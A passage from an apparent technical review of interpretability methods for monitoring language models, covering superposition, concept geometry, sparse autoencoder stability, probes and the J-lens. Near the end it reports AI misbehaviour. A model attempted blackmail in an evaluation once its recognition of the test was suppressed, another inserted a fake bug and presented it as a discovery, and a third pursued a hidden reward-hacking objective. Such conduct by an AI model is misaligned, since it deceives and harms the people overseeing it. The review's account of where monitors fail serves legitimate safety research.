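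In a regular pentagon, each direction has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. A single active feature of strength 1 therefore produces readings of 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The network sets the negative readings to zero, and a learned offset can remove the small positive ones. If two neighbouring features are active together, each adds to the other's reading and this filtering no longer helps. Superposition therefore depends on each feature being absent most of the time. Filtering is also limited because the overlaps grow as more features share the same number of dimensions, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes using the same kind of network.

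In a large space, interference between concepts depends mostly on how many are active at once, and much less on how many the model stores. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.016. If 50 other concepts are active at strength 1, their effects partly cancel and shift the reading of a concept by about 0.11. With 1,000 active, the shift is about 0.49, half the reading from a concept active at strength 1. A model could store 100,000 concepts and keep the interference near 0.11 if each were active on only one token in 2,000, because about 50 would be active at once on average.

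That calculation assumes that concepts are unrelated and lie in random directions, which may not be true of real concepts. Related concepts can lie closer together, as Park and colleagues' language pairs do, and may also tend to appear in the same texts. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their toy result carries over to real networks.

### Correcting for interference

Suppose that two concepts have directions of length 1, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6. An input contains the first at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, so its activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The dot product with each direction gives the raw readings:

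- first concept: 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6
- second concept: 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2

Both readings are too high, and the second is more than twice the true strength. If the second concept were absent, its reading would still be 1.2, enough to set off an alarm with a threshold of 1.

The raw readings are the true strengths multiplied by the matrix of dot products, which has rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Inverting that matrix recovers the strengths:

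- first concept: (2.6 − 0.6 × 2.2) / (1 − 0.6²) = 1.28 / 0.64 = 2
- second concept: (2.2 − 0.6 × 2.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.64 / 0.64 = 1

Correcting the reading for the first concept requires the reading for the second, and therefore the second direction. A monitor that has only the first direction gets 2.6, which could come from 2.6 of the first concept alone or from a mixture of the two.

A probe can also include the correction in its weights. The weights (1, −0.75) give the first concept's true strength directly, since 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2. They differ from the concept's own direction, (1, 0), just as Park and colleagues' reading directions differ from their steering directions. As in the earlier falsehood example, logistic regression automatically shifts a probe's weights towards such values, but only if the second concept varies in the training data.

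Suppose the model stores a third concept in the same two dimensions, with direction (0, 1). The activation (2.6, 0.8) could then contain 2 of the first concept and 1 of the second, or 2.6 of the first and 0.8 of the third. We can't tell which from the activation alone. When there are more directions than dimensions, which is how Elhage and colleagues define superposition, the matrix of dot products has no inverse. Each unit of the third concept also lowers the corrected probe's score by 0.75, which is enough to hide a true case. In two dimensions, no useful set of weights ignores both of the other concepts.

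Sparsity also helps identify which concept is active. If only one of the three concepts can be active at a time, the activation (1.2, 1.6) must be the second concept at strength 2, because it lies on no other concept's direction. Identifying concepts this way still requires a list of their directions, such as a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

Everything so far treats a concept as varying along a line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) looked for exceptions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. In both models, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, as did the months of the year.

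A circle takes two numbers to describe. Place the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, and take the direction that points at Monday:

| Day | Reading along the Monday direction | Reading at right angles to it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

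The first reading doesn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, but the two readings together identify every day. A single direction is still enough to pick out Monday, using a threshold of 0.8 on the first reading, or the weekend, using a direction that points between Saturday and Sunday. But a linear probe on the two readings cuts the circle with a straight line, so it can only select consecutive days and couldn't flag just Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

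Engels and colleagues call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if it can't be split into two simpler features. A feature that combines latitude and longitude can be split, because knowing one tells you little about the other. On a unit circle, however, the two coordinates depend on each other. If the first is 1, for example, the second must be 0.

Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B also use the circles to answer questions such as "Four months from January is". Llama answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, while Mistral answered 125 and 31. Engels and colleagues moved the representation of the starting day or month to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a question that starts with that day or month. GPT-2 also has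 the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can use it.

It is unclear how common such features are. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 dictionary entries, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a measure of irreducibility. But Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples. They suggest that their method may have missed some, or that there may not be many.

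Lee and colleagues collect other shapes, including spirals for the numbers in addition problems and for the periodic table. They also describe two models in which a linear map took a country to its capital, but no linear map took a company to its chief executive, apparently because the training text rarely mentions a company and its chief executive together. A developer therefore can't assume that a rarely discussed concept has a direction, even if the model has learned the facts.

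### Families of concepts

Many concepts belong to a hierarchy, such as Osaka within Japan within Asia. A concept like "animal" has no natural opposite, so subtracting paired words, as with "king" and "queen", doesn't help find its direction. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) give each such concept its own vector. The vectors for a set of alternatives, such as kinds of animal, then form the corners of a many-sided shape. They estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. Random categories formed the same kinds of shape, so the critique of right angles applies here as well.

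In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in the middle layers. For each level of each hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from an item, such as "Osaka", to its parent, "Japan". They used only facts that the model already answered correctly, and tested the maps on branches left out of the fitting. For example, they fitted the place maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method picked the right parent for 52–93% of items, depending on the subject.

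The method worked best with maps restricted to about 150–250 dimensions, out of roughly 3,000–5,000 in the models. Those dimensions hold the whole set of alternatives at a given level, not a single parent such as "in Japan". Each parent has one vector, and the method picks the parent whose vector has the largest dot product with the item's activation. A monitor for one parent could therefore use one direction, but it would have to compare many to place an item in the hierarchy.

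These subspaces also differed by subject. Maps fitted on one subject often still identified parents in another, but steering with them mostly failed, and the underlying subspaces overlapped less. The overall layout was still similar across subjects, with a cluster for each branch and an ordering by depth within it. Models may therefore organise different hierarchies in a similar way but store them in different subspaces. A developer who has mapped one subject would then know what structure to look for in the next, but would still have to find its subspace.

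### Regions instead of directions

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the more radical proposal that a concept is a region around a landmark in activation space. They built a dictionary of 32,000 concepts for DINOv2, a transformer that processes images, and found that the entries overlapped more than random directions would. This doesn't fit the picture of concepts packed as far apart as possible. In their account, an image patch showing a rabbit might combine a position near "rabbit" among the animals with a position near "brown" among the colours.

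The argument rests on how attention heads work. Each head outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1. An average can't lie outside the shape whose corners are the vectors being averaged, so each head's output stays within a bounded region. The attention block adds up these outputs, so its output is bounded too. If concepts are bounded regions like this, a larger dot product with a concept's direction doesn't always mean the concept is more strongly present. For example, a landmark at (4, 0) might have a region that extends 2 units in every direction. The activation (4, 1) lies inside the region and has a dot product of 4 with the direction (1, 0). The activation (9, 3) has a dot product of 9 with the same direction, but it is 5.8 units from the landmark and so lies well outside the region. A monitor that uses the dot product would treat the second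 activation as the stronger case.

Fel and colleagues call this a working hypothesis, and their evidence is preliminary. Mixtures of about ten landmarks per image rebuilt the activations at least as well as the sparse autoencoder did. The argument covers only the output of an attention block, while the residual stream also contains what the MLP blocks add, and a result from one image model may not hold for language models. If the proposal is right, concepts would also be harder to separate, because different collections of regions can add up to the same shape. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles and also of three line segments. A researcher couldn't tell from the final activations alone which collection the model had used, and would need the outputs of individual heads or other intermediate steps.

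### What the shape means for a monitor

The shape of a concept determines what a monitor has to compute:

| Shape | What the monitor computes | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Line | One dot product | Counting another concept that overlaps with the direction |
| Flat subspace | Several dot products and a rule for combining them | Using one number and confusing Tuesday with Sunday |
| Curve | The nearest point on the curve | Jumping between turns of a spiral that pass close to each other |
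| Region | The distance from a landmark | Treating an activation far beyond the landmark as a strong case |

More complex shapes require more labelled examples because they have more parameters to fit. Unlike a simple dot product, a region monitor also requires the developer to choose how to scale each dimension, because distances depend on that scaling.

The number of dimensions a concept needs doesn't determine whether it is separable from other concepts. The days of the week need two dimensions, but if those are perpendicular to the dimensions for months, the two concepts don't interfere with each other. Engels and colleagues revise the superposition hypothesis to describe activations as sums of features that may each have several dimensions and that lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The two concepts in the interference example each need only one direction, yet they interfere with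 each other badly.

We can vary another concept and measure how much the monitor's readings change, whatever shape the monitored concept forms. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, so that neighbouring days are 0.87 apart. If formal language shifts every activation by 0.3 within the circle's plane, each activation is still nearest to its own day, and the monitor names the right day. A shift of 0.5 towards the next day would make the monitor name the wrong day.

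## Does a sparse autoencoder find the same parts each time it is trained?

Correcting for overlapping concepts requires a list of the directions a model uses, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn without labels. If the list describes the model, a second SAE trained from different random starting weights should learn nearly the same list, but often it doesn't. How much this matters for monitoring depends on which directions differ and why.

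### How an SAE works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list of strengths, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an activation:

*strengths = f(encoder matrix × activation + encoder offsets)*

*reconstruction = strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + … + decoder offset*

Each feature therefore has two vectors. The encoder vector determines when the feature is active, and the decoder vector is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. In the original design, f sets negative values to zero, and training minimises:

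*loss = squared distance between activation and reconstruction + α × sum of the strengths*

The second term, called an L1 penalty, pushes most strengths to zero. Decoder vectors usually have a fixed length of 1, because the network could otherwise shrink the penalty by making these vectors longer and the strengths smaller.

A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each token. With k = 2, strengths of 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.1 become 5, 3, 0 and 0. One common set-up for GPT-2 turns the 768 numbers of an activation into 16,384 strengths, at most 64 of which are nonzero.

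Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic made sparse autoencoders popular in 2023 with *Towards Monosemanticity*, which split the activations of a one-layer transformer into features that were easier to interpret than single neurons. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model in *Scaling Monosemanticity: Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check safety properties, such as whether the model would ever lie. This would require separate training runs of the autoencoder to find the same features in the model.

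### How many features come back

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary L1 SAEs trained on GPT-2 from different random seeds learned similar features. SAEs trained only to preserve the model's final output, and not to rebuild its activations, learned features that differed considerably from seed to seed.

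Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested larger dictionaries and TopK SAEs. Because SAE features have no natural order, they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a unique partner in an SAE trained with a different seed, maximizing the overall similarity of the paired vectors. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, about 30% of features were shared between seeds.

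On a smaller model, Pythia 160M, two SAEs with 32,000 features each had 42% of their features in common. The unshared fraction fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and with nine, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the nearest feature in the other SAE was almost unrelated. Anyone searching a single SAE for a concept can therefore miss a feature that another training run would have found.

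Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears when an SAE is retrained. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 after layer 7, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights. For each of the 16,384 features in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder vector whose cosine similarity to that feature's was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Roughly half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of them (the paper's tables give 45% and 52% for what looks like the same setting), and 8–10% in at most 5%.

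The 30% and 75% figures look contradictory, but they measure different things in different models:

| | The 30% figure | The 75% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | an MLP block | the residual stream |
| Features per SAE | 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Vectors compared | encoder and decoder | decoder only |
| Pairing | each feature gets its own partner | several features may match the same one |

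The difference in the last row matters little, since both papers found that the two ways of pairing gave nearly the same matches. The other differences may matter a lot. A feature with a decoder cosine of 0.9 and an encoder cosine of 0.6 counts as a match under the looser rule but not under the stricter one. Paulo and Belrose also found that sharing falls as dictionaries grow. Neither paper applies both rules to both models, so we don't know how much of the gap each difference explains.

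Training settings can change the result just as much. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70m at each of three values of k and compared decoder vectors. With k = 64, 64% of one SAE's features had a match in both of the others. With k = 128 it was 56%, and with k = 256 only 3%, partly because most features had almost stopped firing. Readers therefore need the settings and the matching rule to interpret a general statement such as the one in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that often fewer than 50% of features persist across seeds. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average best cosine, the share of features with a match above 0.7, and the strict encoder-and-decoder share.

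The amount of training data also matters, and good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has had enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was close to the reference after 25–50 million tokens, but only 2% of features passed the strict matching test at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Weak matches could be very misleading; one paired a feature for medical topics with a feature for mathematical expressions and code. More training doesn't fully remove the problem. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of features that almost never reappear levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

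### Two dictionaries for the same space

A feature can fail to reappear even when a second SAE captures exactly the same information. Take four dimensions of activation space. One run learns the standard directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Another learns:

- (½, ½, ½, ½)
- (½, ½, −½, −½)
- (½, −½, ½, −½)
- (½, −½, −½, ½)

All eight vectors have length 1, and the four within each set are perpendicular to each other, so both sets span the same space. But the cosine between any vector in the first set and any vector in the second is 0.5 or −0.5, so the two dictionaries share no features at a threshold of 0.7.

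Both sets of features can rebuild the activation (3, 1, 0, 0) exactly. The first uses strengths 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the second uses 2, 2, 1 and 1. If a TopK SAE may use four features here, its training objective doesn't favour either set. An L1 penalty would favour the first, whose strengths add up to 4 instead of 6. On the activation (1, 1, 1, 1), it would favour the second, whose strengths add up to 2 instead of 4. Whether the penalty favours one set overall therefore depends on which kinds of activation are common.

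This agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2. About 10% of the features in a TopK SAE almost never reappeared, compared with fewer than 1% in L1 SAEs with a similar number of active features. However, the L1 SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83–86% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

Suppose the first number of the activation tracks a dangerous concept. In the first dictionary, one feature measures it, with strength 3. No single feature in the second dictionary does, but half the sum of all four strengths is ½ × (2 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 3. A monitor that used a probe fitted to a combination of features would work with either dictionary, but an alarm tied to the one feature in the first dictionary would have no counterpart if retraining the SAE produced the second.

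Gerasimov and colleagues present evidence that something similar happens in GPT-2. Features that rarely reappear span fewer effective dimensions than stable ones (59–65% of the 768, compared with about 80%), and their main directions in one run also account well for the unstable features of another. But subspaces this large capture much of any vector by chance. A random subspace with 59% of the dimensions would capture about 59% of a random vector's squared length, so only overlap beyond that is informative.

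Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial case with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although they recovered the plane itself much more reliably. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features but, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. The circles for days and months would be natural places to look for this mechanism, because many different sets of directions can cover a circle.

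### Which features fail to return

A developer could ignore the unstable features if they had little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing features from the SAE's reconstruction and putting the result back into GPT-2. Unstable features fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), so the test removed four unstable features for every stable one. Even so, removing the unstable features reduced explained variance only slightly and harmed the model's next-word predictions much less than removing the stable ones did.

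Automatically written explanations of unstable features mostly describe spelling, such as words that start with "wr" or contain "cran". Stable features more often respond to phrases and meanings, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. This is good news for monitoring, because the concepts people want to monitor are closer to what stable features respond to.

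However, the features with the very largest effects can be the least reproducible. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when each one was removed. In five models, including GPT-2, an average of 43.5–48 of the top 50 features had no match in another training run, compared with an expected 19–27 of 50 features chosen at random.

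They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. In the middle layers they studied, these values put 70–99.9% of the variance along a single direction. One feature could represent that direction, but a TopK SAE can also build it from dozens of features that each point partly along it, with their other components cancelling out. Each training run produces a different set. Removing one of these features breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the feature looks important even though it doesn't represent a concept of its own.

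These features make up only about 1% of the dictionary, so the result need not conflict with the removal tests, which sampled features at random. Over the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility. The problem mainly affects researchers who choose features from the top of such a ranking, as is common. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back after training, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models, but the share across the whole dictionary remained between 44% and 68%.

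A developer with only one SAE can estimate which of its features would reappear if it were retrained. Lim and colleagues predicted this with an AUROC of 0.869 from six statistics that take little compute, such as how often a feature fires. The best single predictor was how close a feature's decoder vector is to its nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be more reliable.

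Similar vectors don't guarantee similar behaviour, because two features can point the same way and fire on different inputs. For the stable features that Lim and colleagues examined at k = 64 and 128, matched pairs fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) reports a harder test on models that process images. Li removed a feature, separately removed its best match in another SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. The two changes were close for 12–70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. Li included pairs with low cosine similarity, which partly explains the low end of that range.

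### Splitting and absorption

Even an SAE that returned the same features every time it was trained might divide concepts in a way that doesn't suit a monitor. Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting, in which a larger and sparser dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Braun and colleagues point out that a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own entry. A monitor that reads one feature for deception in a small dictionary may need someone to find ten in a larger one.

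Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption*, is harder to notice. An SAE may have a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the word "lion". The general feature should also fire on "lion", but it may not, because the specific feature already represents the initial L.

Training for sparsity favors this arrangement. Suppose that a request for help with any cyberattack adds (1, 0) to an activation, and that asking for ransomware adds (0, 1). Ransomware is a kind of cyberattack, so a ransomware request's activation is (1, 1). With one feature for each direction, the SAE needs two active features whose strengths add up to 2. If the ransomware feature points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can reconstruct (1, 1) alone at a strength of 1.41. This lowers an L1 penalty, and in a TopK SAE it lets another feature be active. The encoder then learns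 to keep the general feature at zero on ransomware requests.

An operator who sets an alarm on the general feature will miss all of the ransomware requests. If these are 30 of every 100 attacks, the alarm catches at most 70. Yet it could catch every attack in a test set without ransomware, and the examples that activate the feature would all look correct. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) avoids this gap because it scores 1 on both kinds of request. The operator could also add the ransomware feature to the alarm, but only after discovering that this feature had absorbed part of the concept.

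Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. They expect absorption to increase with longer training, but SAEs with different seeds become more alike as they train longer.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues concluded more broadly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that SAEs don't find a canonical set of features, meaning a complete set whose members can't be broken down further. Larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones lack, so no dictionary size is the correct one. An SAE trained on another SAE's decoder vectors can also split features into parts, as when a feature for Einstein broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Paulo and Belrose similarly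 describe an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. Failing to find a deception feature in a dictionary therefore doesn't show that the model lacks one.

### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, and a monitor that reads only SAE features can't see what is missing. The usual score, the share of variance explained, can make the missing part look negligible when one direction dominates. Delisle and Tan show that, in this case:

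*share unexplained overall ≈ (1 − dominant direction's share of variance) × share unexplained elsewhere*

Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations. But about 99.9% of the total variance lay along one direction, which is easy to rebuild and carries little of the text's content. The SAEs failed to explain 33% of the remaining variance. The problem depends on how developers prepare the activations. Several public collections of SAEs, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, explained nearly the same share of the remaining variance as of the total.

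The part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct also affects the model's predictions. When Braun and colleagues replaced GPT-2's layer 6 activations with an ordinary SAE's reconstructions, the model's average prediction loss rose from 3.14 to about 3.28. Delisle and Tan cite work by Engels, Smith and Tegmark showing that a linear function of the original activation predicts much of the reconstruction error, so the error is not simply random. A concept that lies partly in the missing part will give a weaker reading through SAE features than through a probe on the full activation.

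### Plausible labels on a random network

Researchers usually judge SAE features by whether they make sense. In an automated version, one language model reads text on which a feature fires and writes an explanation, and a second model uses that explanation to predict whether the feature fires on new text. Accurate predictions give the feature a high score, which seems to show that it represents something learned by the model the SAE was trained on.

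Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested that assumption in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on untrained transformers with random weights and still got plausible explanations of the features. This can happen because activations depend on the input token even in a random network. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires on one particular word, and "fires on this word" will be an accurate explanation.

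Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control on GPT-2 and added a comparison across seeds. The random network again produced features with high explanation scores, but hardly any of them reappeared reliably, while a large group of the trained network's features did. Comparing seeds revealed a failure that the explanation scores had missed. But recurrence does not prove that a feature is meaningful, let alone that it keeps its meaning through a long conversation.

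### SAE features against ordinary probes

Someone who already knows which concept to monitor can collect labelled examples and fit a linear probe without an SAE. SAE features would still be worth using if they made probes more accurate or more reliable on new inputs. There was some reason to expect this, since a probe limited to a few meaningful features has fewer chances to pick up a misleading cue.

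*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on SAE features with standard methods when there were few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or changes in the inputs. The SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard probes and choosing among them for each task gave no consistent improvement over the standard probes alone.

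In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a more negative result when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts (*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*). Linear probes on the full activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt absent from their training data. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the full-activation probes on the new kinds of prompt. Linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions also did clearly worse on those prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. The team made SAE research a lower priority as a result.

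Better SAEs might narrow the gap, but more reproducible features alone aren't enough. Delisle and Tan fitted probes for sentiment, emotion and news topics, using 20 features from either their corrected SAEs or the standard ones. The average accuracy across the four datasets differed by less than one percentage point between the two kinds of SAE in every model, even where the correction had made the top-ranked features far more reproducible.

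### More repeatable dictionaries and other uses

Several groups have changed how they train SAEs in response to seed dependence. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) observed in *Aligned Training* that many features have an encoder vector almost perpendicular to their decoder vector, so what activates the feature has little to do with what it adds to the reconstruction. Their method forces the dot product of the two vectors to equal 1 for every feature. On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, this improved reconstruction, nearly eliminated features that never fire, and made dictionaries from different seeds more alike. They haven't shown that it works for much larger models.

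A small L1 penalty can also make a TopK SAE more consistent between training runs. With GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that adding one raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction each changed by less than 1%.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that had reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Probes using only its best feature were slightly more accurate (67.3% against 65.6%), but it scored slightly lower on two tests of removing specific concepts. The method requires training several SAEs first, and the brief final training made some features less reproducible.

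Agreement between SAEs can also be artificial. Two SAEs with the same starting weights, data and settings would match perfectly even if their features meant nothing. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, which may explain part of the similarity other researchers found between layers. Brzozowski and Chung also attribute the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, another design, to a shared starting point.

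SAEs have a clearer advantage in suggesting concepts that no one has thought to label. Engels and colleagues found the circles for weekdays and months this way. A developer could likewise use an SAE to discover a suspicious pattern, then collect examples of it to fit and test an ordinary probe. The finished monitor wouldn't depend on the SAE, so it wouldn't matter whether retraining the SAE produced the same feature.

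## Are there more reliable ways to divide or read activations?

An SAE's dictionary depends partly on its random initial weights. Other methods derive their units from the words a model could output, from whole sentences, from the model's own neurons, or from a theory of what activations contain.

### Reading the words a model could say

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives every token in a model's vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The method has four steps:

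1. Run the model on a prompt and take the activation at one token and one layer.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change the final-layer vectors at that token and all later ones.
3. Average these tables over token positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix per layer.
4. Multiply any new activation by that matrix and then by the model's own output weights.

Leaving out a normalisation step, the result is:

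*token scores = output weights × average Jacobian × activation*

The averaging shows what a direction generally makes the model likely to say, rather than its effect in one prompt. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score of "eight" by 4 in a prompt about spiders' legs and not at all in three other prompts, but raises the score of "spider" by 2 in all four. In the first prompt alone, the direction looks like "eight". On average it raises "eight" by 1 and "spider" by 2, so the lens reads it as "spider". An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies the output weights directly. The two methods agree in the last few layers, but the logit lens gives less readable results in earlier layers.

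A vocabulary usually has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so combining all the J-lens vectors could produce almost any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be made by combining only a few of the vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative strengths. In the middle layers, about 25 vectors are active at a typical token. Most of the activation lies outside the J-space, and the active vectors together never explain more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

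### Swapping one word for another

That small share has a large effect on some tasks. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" ranks high in the J-lens readout even though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answered 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

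In a further test, the researchers fitted an ordinary difference-of-means probe for each unspoken intermediate, such as "China" when a prompt describes the country without naming it and asks for its capital. They split each probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside held only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers held the relevant J-space readings at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. A probe could therefore detect the intermediate accurately from a part of the activation that has little influence on the answer.

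Other tasks hardly use the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another experiment, the model broke lines at roughly the right width while no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers appeared only when a question required the model to report the line's length or calculate with it.

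This matters for monitoring because a harmful behaviour could also become automatic. The researchers don't claim that all strategic reasoning passes through the J-space, and they have no rule for predicting which tasks will use it.

### What a word in the readout means

The J-lens represents concepts as separate words and doesn't show how they relate. "Fake" appeared when Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, which it then ignored, and when Sonnet 4.5 read an artificial test scenario. It also appeared when Opus 4.6 was about to insert a fake bug into some code and present it as a discovery. An alarm on "fake" would go off both when a model spots a deception and when it commits one.

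Words can also appear because they are related to the input. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readout included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". A concept appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was given no instruction, though less often than when it was told to think about the concept. A concept whose name takes several tokens shows up in pieces, if at all, so a reader has to notice that "prompt" and "injection" belong together.

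Researchers have still used the lens to find things that the model's replies didn't reveal. In one test, an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which the assistant could use for blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it recognised in its written reasoning that the scenario was a test. After the researchers removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fictional" and "simulation", explicit recognition fell to 3% and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs. It still didn't attempt blackmail in most runs, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

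They also tested a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's replies during training. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 words in the readout at the start of its replies, even on unrelated questions, and neither word appeared for a comparison model. But the researchers knew the hidden objective, so they knew which words to look for. Someone investigating an unknown problem would have to pick out the relevant words from a long list, and some readouts make no sense to people.

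### Turning an activation into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study:

- The verbalizer takes an activation, inserted where a token's vector would normally go, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
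- The reconstructor sees only the explanation and produces an activation. It is a shortened copy that stops at the layer under study.

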